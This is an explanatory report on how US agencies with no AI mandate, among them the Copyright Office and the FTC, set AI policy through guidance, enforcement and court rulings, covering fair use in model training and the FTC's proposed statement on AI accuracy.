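# How Agencies Without an AI Mandate Set AI Policy

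## How agencies come to decide AI questions they were not set up for

Few countries have a regulator built for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so much public policy on the technology comes from bodies that lawmakers created for other jobs, such as copyright offices, trade commissions, standards institutes, drug regulators and privacy authorities. A copyright office may have to work out whether a company can train a model on novels without paying the novelists, and a drug regulator whether software that reads X-rays is fit for sale. The result is policy by default, in which an agency decides an AI question because its existing powers happen to cover it, not because a legislature chose it for the task.

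Most of the examples come from the United States, because Congress has passed no general AI statute as of December 2026. According to the law-firm tracker *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation*, Senator Marsha Blackburn's broad federal bill was a discussion draft in March 2026, and no such bill has become law since. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists narrower measures, including an act on AI training, an order on exporting American AI products and a budget-office memorandum on the government's own use of AI. None of these creates a regulator for AI companies.

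Congress defined AI in 2020, and that definition still holds, but on 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers, for now, the same systems as the statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

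### Agencies, mandates and tools

An agency is a public body that carries out a statute. The statute gives it a mandate, meaning its tasks and the powers it may use for them, and the agency has no others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, is a typical case. Five commissioners head it, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets them bring cases against unfair or deceptive business practices in most of the economy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has a single head and sits inside the Department of Health and Human Services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards and cannot punish anyone.

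Agencies have several tools, and these differ a good deal in how far they bind. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Tool | What the agency does | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Sets out facts and its reading of the law | Nobody |
| Policy statement | Announces how it means to read or enforce a statute | Nobody outside the agency |
| Investigation | Demands documents and testimony | The firm under investigation, which must answer but need not yet change its conduct |
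| Enforcement order | Orders a firm to stop a practice, pay or accept conditions, often in a settlement | The firm in the case |
| Approval | Decides whether a product may go on sale | Any firm that wants to sell such a product |
| Rule | Writes a regulation with the force of law, in the United States usually after public notice and comment | Everyone within the rule's scope |

Reports and policy statements are forms of guidance, and guidance has more effect than its legal status suggests. A company that learns from a policy statement that the FTC's commissioners regard some practice as deceptive knows what they may sue over next. Guidance is also quicker to issue than a rule. To make a rule, officials must publish a proposal, read the comments, answer the serious ones and then defend the result in court, which can easily take years. These advantages probably help explain why two prominent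 American decisions on AI, the Copyright Office's report on training data and the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, are guidance and not rules.

Approval differs from the other tools because it puts the burden of proof on the seller. The manufacturer must show the FDA that a device meets the legal standard, so the agency can keep the device off the market without first finding an injured patient. No federal statute requires a similar showing for a general-purpose AI model. An agency concerned about such a model must usually wait for conduct that it can bring under an existing statute, and then investigate.

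### Three routes to policy by default

An old statute may be worded broadly enough to cover AI. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices without listing them, so it covers a false claim about a chatbot just as it covers one about a vacuum cleaner. In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other enforcement agencies announced that their existing powers applied to automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues from the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, applies this principle to the statutes of labour, education, housing and financial regulators and makes more than 80 recommendations.

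Sometimes a president or a legislature assigns an AI question to the agency whose existing work is closest to it. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which usually regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI. Axios reported that legal experts think this task, and another that the order gave to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could go beyond what Congress has authorised. Their doubt is reasonable, because a president can use an executive order to set officials' priorities and deadlines but cannot give an agency authority over AI that it lacks under its statutes. In June 2026 the president gave agencies further tasks, including protecting government systems against AI-enabled attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's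 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Lawmakers also give legal effect to guidance that agencies wrote for voluntary use. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework as advice in January 2023, and *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) pointed out that it has effect only where organisations choose to adopt it. Texas legislators then passed a 2025 AI statute that gives firms a defence against liability if they discover their own violations and substantially comply with a companion to that framework.

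These routes can combine. The FTC's statement on AI accuracy began with a presidential order, but its only possible legal basis is the general language of Section 5. The routes also differ in how closely the results match what the legislature intended. Congress deliberately left "unfair" and "deceptive" open because nobody could list every future abuse, and an FTC case against a fraudulent AI product is close to what it had in mind. It is much harder to argue that Congress intended anything like a disclosure standard for AI models when it wrote the FCC's telecommunications powers.

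### What "non-expert" means

A non-expert agency here means one whose expertise is in something other than AI. The FDA's reviewers know how to read a clinical trial, and a housing regulator's lawyers know how to recognize discrimination by a landlord. These agencies mostly lack the mandate and staff to judge the safety of AI systems themselves, for example whether a model behaves in use as it did in testing, or what an attacker could do with it.

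Defenders of the existing arrangement think agencies already have the expertise that matters. They argue that AI mostly harms people in particular settings, such as when it rejects a loan or rental application or misses a tumour, and that officials who have spent their careers on loans, rentals or tumours will recognise the harm sooner than a computer scientist would. The report by Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues is organised along these lines, with chapters on different fields that each describe the risks AI brings there. The argument is a good one for harms of this sort, but it has little bearing on a risk that begins inside the model and belongs to no particular field.

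Staffing is also a problem. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 percent of new machine-learning PhDs in 2020 went into industry, 24 percent into academia, and fewer than 2 percent into government. An agency without such people has to rely heavily on what companies tell it. It can hire consultants or borrow staff, but it still needs someone inside who knows which questions to ask.

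### The 2020 survey of agency authority

In 2019, President Trump ordered a review of federal agencies' powers over AI applications. The Office of Management and Budget issued instructions on 17 November 2020, about sixteen months late. Each agency with regulatory powers was to publish a plan by May 2021 listing the statutes that gave it authority over AI, the information it collected from firms, the barriers it saw and the actions it intended to take.

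Lawrence and colleagues searched for these plans in the autumn of 2022. They could not find out which agencies had to write one. They asked a member of the responsible committee, got no answer, and checked 41 agencies that seemed likely to be covered. Five had posted a plan. The Department of Energy had entered "None" in every section, and the foreign aid agency had named no statutes. Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency gave some detail. Only the Department of Health and Human Services gave something like a full inventory, with 11 statutes, more than 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The researchers found no plan from the Department of Transportation, which oversees the safety of cars and aircraft, or from Commerce, Homeland Security, or Housing and Urban Development.

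Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues write that only the health department appears to have answered in detail, which seems right. They write elsewhere that it alone complied, which is a little too strong given the other four. The health department also had a head start because it had been working on an AI strategy, and the FDA already had an action plan for medical devices that use AI.

The other agencies' silence is hard to interpret, because some may have replied privately and the count ended in November 2022, just before ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject in Washington. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford follow-up with data to October 2024, found much higher compliance with later directives, though those mostly concerned agencies' own use of AI. The earlier survey still shows that an agency can hold power over AI for years without realizing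 it, and that policy then depends by default on which agencies happen to examine their powers.

### How courts read an old statute

An agency that reads an old statute as covering AI may have to defend that reading in court, which has been harder since 2024. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judge would have chosen another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now use independent judgement about what a federal statute means (Congressional Research Service, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, 2024).

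Under an older case, *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), courts still give weight to an agency's opinion, depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent over time. Congress can also give an agency discretion directly, and then judges mainly check that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set.

The change matters for AI because statutes written before the technology are bound to be unclear about it. Under *Chevron*, that favoured the agency. Now a judge decides the question, and the judge may know less about AI than the agency does. *Skidmore* also affects which guidance is worth writing, because a long report that works through the arguments on each side has some chance of persuading a court, while a short statement that reverses the agency's earlier position has much less. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues expected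 the ruling and urged agencies to base their proposals on a close reading of the statutes, but they did not assess how any of their own recommendations would fare in court.

### The major questions doctrine

Some claims of power also face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to take a step of extraordinary economic and political significance. A merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Court is most suspicious when an agency claims to "discover in a long-extant statute an unheralded power" that would transform its role, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Opponents of a sweeping AI rule issued under a statute from 1914 or 1934 could readily argue that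 it fits this description.

The doctrine's strength is now in some doubt. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that a 1977 emergency statute did not let the president impose tariffs. The statute allowed him to "regulate" imports, and no president before 2025 had used it for a tariff. Chief Justice John Roberts invoked the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin notes that Barrett now treats the doctrine as just ordinary interpretation, and he expects the doctrine to matter less than once seemed likely.

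This should not reassure an agency with large plans for AI, because all six justices in the majority refused to stretch the word "regulate" and needed no special doctrine to do it. A weaker major questions doctrine, combined with *Loper Bright*, may leave agencies with about as much authority as they had before. The legal risk depends largely on the tool an agency uses. A single enforcement case against a company that lied about its product is familiar work for the FTC and is unlikely to be challenged on either ground. A federal rule that displaced many states' AI laws at once would invite challenges on both.

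### Who controls the agency

*Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Court decided on 29 June 2026, concerns who directs an agency rather than how much it may do, which is the subject of *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court had allowed Congress to shield FTC commissioners from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and dozens of other agencies have similar protections in their statutes. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of misconduct. The reason given in their dismissal letters, which DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) quotes, was that their service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three,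 so the president can now remove FTC commissioners at will.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who wields part of it must answer to him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: writing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. The Court left room for a body that exercises no executive power, so a commission that only wrote reports might keep its independence, but an agency that can use those three powers to compel AI companies to act most likely cannot.

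The Court made an exception for the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom he had accused of mortgage fraud, while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes Roberts on the "tradition of central banking protected from political interference". DLA Piper stresses that the ruling is interim. It requires notice and a chance to respond before a removal for cause, but leaves open whether the accusation against Cook would justify one. The exception has limited relevance to AI, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks and could address the models they use.

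*Slaughter* changes a good deal for the commissions but little for the FDA or NIST, whose heads the president could already dismiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that Congress had designed bodies such as the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to base their decisions on nonpartisan expertise and technical knowledge, the ABA Journal reported. That was one of the better arguments for leaving AI questions to them. A commissioner whom the president can dismiss over policy has less freedom to act on that expertise, and a reading of Section 5 that suits one president's AI policy may not outlast his term.

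Congress can respond by taking powers back from the commissions, though Gorsuch expects that any president would veto such a bill. It can also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the other party, before a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may slow an agency down or leave it unable to act. The drafters of any new AI regulator would probably have to choose between giving a commission the power to write binding rules for AI companies and protecting its members from dismissal.

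## The US Copyright Office and the use of copyrighted works to train models

The US Copyright Office, a department of the Library of Congress, registers creative works and advises Congress on copyright law. It has about 450 staff and no authority over AI companies. But it has written a report that is probably the fullest official American analysis of whether a company may train a model on books, pictures and music without the copyright owners' permission. The report is not legally binding. The Justice Department has since urged a court to give part of it no deference, and the president has tried to dismiss the official who issued it.

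### From registering works to advising on AI

Shira Perlmutter has been Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, since 2020. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, she listed her duties under the Copyright Act, which include registering works, conducting studies, advising Congress and assisting courts and other agencies. The Register can also write regulations to carry out the Act, but federal judges decide whether a particular use of a work is lawful.

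The Copyright Office first dealt with AI in registering works. In March 2023 it told applicants that copyright protects only what a human being has created, and a federal appeals court endorsed that position in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). According to Perlmutter, the Office has registered more than 7,000 claims for works that include AI-generated material, after the applicants disclaimed the machine-made parts. The Office applies the human-authorship principle itself when it reviews applications, but it can only advise on the use of copyrighted works to train models.

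In August 2023 the Office published questions about how developers collect works, how fair use applies to training and what licences exist. It received more than 10,000 comments and has responded with a three-part report. In Part 1 (July 2024) the Office urged Congress to create a right against unauthorised digital replicas of real people. In Part 2 (January 2025) it concluded that writing a prompt is unlikely to make someone the author of the result. It released Part 3, on training, on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final version in the near future, with no substantive changes.

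### Which steps in training copy a work

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so a developer who copies it needs a licence or a defence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) examines where copying occurs in the training process. To build a dataset, developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and filter them, making new copies at nearly every step. Deleting the files later does not undo the infringement. Developers then copy the dataset to fast storage and feed it to the model in batches, which creates temporary copies that may last long enough to count as copies in law.

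It is harder to say whether the finished model is itself a copy. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Some commenters told the Office that weights hold only abstractions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge said that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, against roughly 80,000 gigabytes for the images it was trained on. No compression could fit all those images into so small a file. But an image model given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produced a nearly identical copy of a portrait in its training data. The prompt contained only a name, so the portrait must have come from the weights. A JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers, and it is still a copy. The Office therefore concluded that weights can infringe only where a model has memorised a substantial part of a protected work.

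This seems right, but it has an awkward consequence for models whose weights anyone can download. A person who copies weights that contain memorised works may infringe even if they played no part in the training. The Office noted that users had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a month. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), a federal court in California had already allowed such a claim to proceed against a company that had only downloaded and used a trained model.

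Copying can continue after training. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they look up documents in response to a question, copy them and add them to the user's prompt. The answers may also reproduce protected text. The Office left the question of who is liable for such answers to a later part of its report.

### How the Office applies fair use

Fair use is the main defence for this copying, and the developer has to prove it. The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

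When courts consider the purpose of a use, they mostly ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new with a different aim and does not simply replace the original. The Office expects that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, since a system that corrects grammar serves a different purpose from the detective novels it was trained on. How transformative the training is depends on what the developer does with the model. The case for transformative use is strong if the model moderates social media posts, but weak if the developer trains it further on a cartoon series so that it can draw the characters. If a music generator competes for the same listeners as the recordings it was trained on, the Office considers the use "at best, modestly transformative".

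The Office rejected two arguments that developers had offered for treating all training as transformative. Some said that training extracts only statistical patterns, not the author's expression. The Office answered that language models learn how writers select and arrange words, which is what copyright protects. Others compared training to human learning. The Office replied that a student may not copy every book in a library to learn from them, and that a person's memory of a book is imperfect, while a developer's copy is exact. The point about the student is sound, but it mainly concerns how a reader obtains the books and does not explain why a developer who has bought a copy should pay again to learn from it.

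Commercial use weighs against fair use. Nonprofit status does not guarantee a different result, because a company can fund a nonprofit to assemble data and then sell a product built on it. The Office also considers knowing use of pirated works a factor against fair use, but not a decisive one.

The nature of the work usually matters less. Novels and music get more protection than news or computer code, and unpublished works get more than published ones. Developers normally copy whole works, so the amount used counts against them. The leading exception is the 2015 *Google Books* case, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of complete books because full-text search needs the full text and users saw only short snippets. The Office considers this justification weaker for AI, because training doesn't require any particular book. But it accepts that developers may need whole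 works in bulk, and it counts in their favor any filters that stop a model from reproducing the text.

The Office went furthest on market harm. It began with two familiar kinds. Authors lose sales when developers use pirated libraries or when chatbots print long passages of their work. They can also lose licence fees, if a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. Such markets have appeared for stock photographs, news, music and academic books, and the image library Shutterstock reportedly earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. The Office acknowledged that the argument from lost fees is partly circular, because nobody needs to buy a licence for a use that is already fair.

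The Office also counted market dilution as a harm. If people used a model trained on romance novels to publish thousands of new ones, readers with limited money and time would buy fewer novels by human authors, including those whose books trained the model. This would happen even if none of the new novels resembled any particular book. Similarly, AI-generated songs on streaming services would reduce human musicians' royalties, because the services divide a pool of royalties among everything that listeners play. The Office relied on the statute, which refers to the "effect" on a work's potential market without limiting the kind of effect, but it admitted that this was "uncharted territory".

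Meta objected that competition from works of the same type has never counted as harm under this factor, and it could cite an appeals court decision on video games, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Copyright also gives nobody a monopoly on a genre or style, so the dilution theory counts an injury that the author could not otherwise sue over. The theory fits the wording of the statute better than it fits past cases. In its favour, no earlier technology could turn copies of authors' work into competing work on this scale, and judges had little occasion to consider the problem before.

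### Two models compared

The table applies the Office's reasoning to two hypothetical cases. In the first, a company downloads novels from a pirate site and sells a chatbot that writes fiction, with few limits on what it will reproduce. In the second, a university laboratory builds a model that tracks how scientific vocabulary changes, using scholarly articles it can read under a subscription licence.

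| Factor | Commercial fiction model | University research model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Weak: the output entertains the same readers, the company sells it, and the company knew the copies were pirated | Strong: the model does research, not publishing, and the laboratory had lawful access |
| Nature of the work | Against fair use, because novels are highly creative | Mildly favourable, because the articles are published and mostly factual |
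| Amount taken | Against: whole novels, and users can extract passages | Little weight either way: whole articles, but the public sees only statistics |
| Market effect | Strongly against: lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution | Slight, unless publishers already sell licences for this kind of analysis |

The company would very probably lose and the laboratory would probably win. If the subscription expressly allowed training, the laboratory would not need fair use. Most commercial developers fall between these cases. A company might buy every novel, block long quotations and sell a general assistant that can also write fiction. The assistant's purpose is fairly transformative, and the filters help the company's argument about the amount taken, so a judge's decision may well depend on licence fees and market dilution.

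The Office did not ask Congress to change the law, a cautious position given that commenters had shown little support for changing the statute. It preferred to let copyright owners and developers negotiate, and it opposed a compulsory licence, which would let developers use any work for a set fee on terms fixed by law. If negotiations failed in some field, it suggested extended collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses a whole class of works but individual owners may withdraw theirs.

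### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Under *Skidmore*, judges may give the report only as much weight as its reasoning merits. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use within seven weeks of the report's release. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. In both cases, authors had sued over the use of their books to train language models. Both judges found the training highly transformative, and Alsup called it "spectacularly so", a phrase the Justice Department later quoted in the brief published as The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026).

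Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning that the Office had rejected. He called it "unthinkable" to charge people every time they draw on a book they have read, and he compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. He was stricter than the Office about piracy. He held that the training itself was fair use, but he treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and refused to excuse it. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

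Chhabria came much closer to the Office on market harm. He reasoned that language models could flood the market with competing books, and that developers would therefore generally have to pay for the works they train on. But he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had hardly argued the point and offered little evidence for it. His remarks on dilution were not necessary to the result and bind no other court. Their close resemblance to the Office's theory does not by itself show that he took it from the report. He was also more lenient than Alsup about pirated downloads, which he judged by their purpose of training models.

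The company in the example above would therefore face different problems before the two judges. Alsup would probably rule against it over the pirated library, whatever happened to the market for novels. Chhabria would need sales figures or similar evidence from authors that AI-written fiction was displacing theirs.

Later litigation has not settled the disagreement. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, described the district court decisions to date as few, narrow and dependent on their facts, with appeals under way. The most closely watched case is The New York Times' suit against OpenAI in New York. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the newspaper argues that the judge should follow the Supreme Court and the regional appeals court, not the recent trial-court rulings. Both sides were still contesting the evidence that autumn. OpenAI's own account,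 *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, states that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

### The Justice Department's brief

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI in the New York litigation. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) noted that this appears to be the first time the federal government has taken a position in a case about AI training. The judge is free to ignore the statement. The Copyright Office has often helped form the government's position in major fair use cases, but here the government told the court that the Register's understanding "does not warrant deference", citing *Loper Bright*.

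The Department and the Office both consider much training transformative, and both accept that a model's output may infringe if it reproduces a protected work. They disagree mainly over whether a judge should consider training and output together. Sag, a law professor who had told the Office that training is highly transformative, points out that the Department's conclusion depends on separating training from any infringing output. The Department argues that training shows nothing to the public and so cannot take customers from anyone. The Office also distinguishes the two stages, but it holds that nobody trains a model for its own sake and that a judge must look at what the model is for.

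The Office has the stronger argument here. In the brief that The Intercept published, the Department calls training transformative because the resulting models can edit emails, translate and write skits, and it counts the models' creative benefits in favour of fair use. Since the Department relies on the benefits of outputs, it cannot easily exclude the harm they do. The Department also accuses the Register of ignoring the cases that require a separate analysis of each use, but the report has a section on those cases.

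The Department's argument about dilution is stronger. It says an output can cause the kind of harm copyright recognises only if it is substantially similar to a protected work. As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to see how the sentences worked. The Department argues that, under the dilution theory, she would have owed him damages for everything she published afterwards. The Department's example doesn't account for the difference in scale on which Chhabria and the Office relied, but neither of them could cite an earlier case in which dilution had changed the result.

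The brief also covers less than the headlines about it suggested. The Department addressed only copying during training and did not defend how developers had acquired the works, so the brief gives little help to a company that got them from a pirate site.

### Perlmutter's dismissal

On 8 May 2025, President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Register of Copyrights. The Copyright Office released Part 3 the next day, and the administration dismissed Perlmutter, the Register, the day after, as Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her and that the president had no power to install Blanche.

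A district judge declined to reinstate Perlmutter in July 2025. On 10 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled by two votes to one that she could stay in office while her appeal continued. The majority stressed that she advises Congress and said the president had probably interfered unlawfully with that role. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, and the Court refused on 30 June 2026, the day after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The refusal keeps Perlmutter in her post for now but leaves open who may remove the Register, which Lowenstein Sandler notes is the issue in the underlying case.

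The report's role in Perlmutter's dismissal is disputed. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence and linked the dismissal to her unwillingness to approve the use of copyrighted works for AI training. The White House gave no reason in its message to her, and the government argued in court that the president could remove her without one. The administration had also begun to replace the Library's leadership before Part 3 appeared, when it dismissed Hayden over other complaints, so Perlmutter might have been removed anyway. The Office, having just lost the Librarian, may also have hurried the report out before anyone could stop it. The sequence of events does not prove that the report contributed to her dismissal, but it probably did, given what the Justice Department later wrote about it.

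The Office has been slow to issue the final version. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025) reported in July that it had not yet appeared. Perlmutter cited the pre-publication text in her May 2026 testimony, and in September Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* still described the report as prepublication. A final version would be no more binding, but lawyers could cite it without the objection that it was unfinished.

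### What the Office's position means for safety

The Office's reasoning gives developers a motive to use data they bought or licensed, and to keep records that prove it. The settlement in *Bartz* has surely done more than the report to make companies careful about pirated books. Purchase and licensing records could also help a safety auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on dangerous laboratory methods or on the questions in a test it later took. But lawfully obtained data can still be unsafe, since a licensed chemistry archive may contain more hazardous knowledge than a pirated collection of novels.

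The Office left rules on transparency to a planned Part 4, so in Part 3 it does not ask anyone to publish a list of training data. Until a law requires this, the threat of copyright suits may encourage secrecy, since a company that names its sources tells copyright owners whom to sue. Outside researchers would then know less about what went into a model.

The Office also gives developers credit for filters that stop their models from producing protected text. Companies can use similar methods to block instructions for weapons, but a developer can do very well on the copyright test with a filter that recognises only song lyrics. Filters are easier to maintain when a company runs the model on its own computers than when it releases the weights, because people who download a model can remove them. This, together with the risk that weights contain memorised works, gives companies some reason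 to keep models closed. The Office did not set out to choose between closed models, which are easier to monitor and withdraw, and open ones, which are easier for independent researchers to examine.

Licence fees would raise the cost of entering the industry. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the Office that the fees would leave AI to the largest technology companies, and the Justice Department has since made the same argument. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training, replied that small firms could share revenue with authors and pay nothing in advance. The Office answered that competition concerns do not change the fair use analysis and that antitrust agencies can deal with them. It added that computing power may cost small developers more than licences would. Fewer developers might be easier for a safety regulator to supervise, but each would have more power, and the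 Office had no reason to weigh these effects against each other.

The Copyright Office's questions in 2023 covered copying, fair use and licences, but not whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or whether its developer could control it. The Office was also limited in which benefits it could count, because courts look mainly for benefits connected with the creation of new works. It mentioned medical research and vehicle safety among the claimed benefits of AI, but concluded that unlicensed training brought no further copyright-related benefit that would change the balance. The Justice Department cited national security in its brief as a reason to make training easier. Neither body considered whether some models should be harder to train because of what they can do.

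## The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on AI accuracy and state law

The Copyright Office can only advise on AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take companies to court. In July 2026 its commissioners proposed a policy statement about companies that steer their AI systems away from accurate answers. They argued that a company that does this without telling its users may be deceiving them, even if it is trying to comply with state law, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception. The statement would not be legally binding, but it would give AI companies an argument against state regulation.

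### How the FTC decides what is deceptive

The FTC set out its test for deception under Section 5 in a 1983 policy statement. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that often criticises regulation, quotes its three elements in comments on the new proposal:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead.
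2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Its 2025 case against Workado is a simple example. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that testing put the figure at 53 percent for general text, little better than chance. The 98 percent figure was a factual claim, a reasonable customer would believe it, and few people would pay for a detector that inaccurate. Even the proposal's critics accept that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, a principle Sayyed (2026) supports with this case and others, including one against the "robot lawyer" service DoNotPay.

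The Commission relies on deception alone in the new statement, but it also has a separate power to act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In 2023 the FTC used this power against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) quotes the Commission's finding that the harm fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women customers.

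### The Rytr order

Section 5 is so general that its meaning can change with the Commission's majority. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that turned a few words about a product into a detailed customer review, including details the subscriber had never supplied. In September 2024, when Lina Khan was chair, the FTC voted 3–2 along party lines to accuse Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. The final order, in December, barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

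Andrew Ferguson, then one of the two Republican commissioners, dissented. He argued that the tool had lawful uses and that the Commission should not ban a product because some customer might commit fraud with it. He became chairman in January 2025, and on 22 December 2025 the Commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. The president had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to look for such orders.

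Neither the statute nor the facts about Rytr had changed in the meantime. But Ferguson has been fairly consistent about whether toolmakers are responsible for what their customers do. In 2024 he objected to blaming a toolmaker for its customers' fraud, and the Commission now objects that Colorado may hold AI developers liable for their customers' discrimination.

### Executive Order 14365 and the proposal

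President Trump directed the FTC to address this subject in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. Section 7 gave the agency 90 days to explain when the FTC Act preempts, or displaces, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order singled out Colorado's AI Act as a law that might force models to produce false results. An order from July 2025 had already directed federal agencies not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

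The FTC missed its 90-day deadline of 11 March 2026, which some online accounts mistakenly give as the date of the statement. On 10 March, TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, had written to urge the commissioners to take public comments before issuing the statement. It counted 13 FTC consumer protection cases involving AI, none of which appeared to have led to a ruling on the merits, so the Commission had almost no settled law on AI to summarise. It also reminded Ferguson that in 2024 he had criticised agencies that "announce de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement".

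The FTC (2026) announced the proposal on 1 July after a 2–0 vote. Only two of the Commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, and two days earlier the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss commissioners at will. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, at 91 Fed. Reg. 41,638, and the Commission accepted comments until 31 July. The Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

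### The Commission's argument

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the Commission's reasoning in full. The Commission says that AI companies have marketed their systems, "explicitly and implicitly", as designed to do what users ask, faithfully and accurately, so users reasonably expect those systems to aim for accuracy. It argues that a company is therefore likely to mislead users if it trains its system to pursue another objective without telling them. Its example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices".

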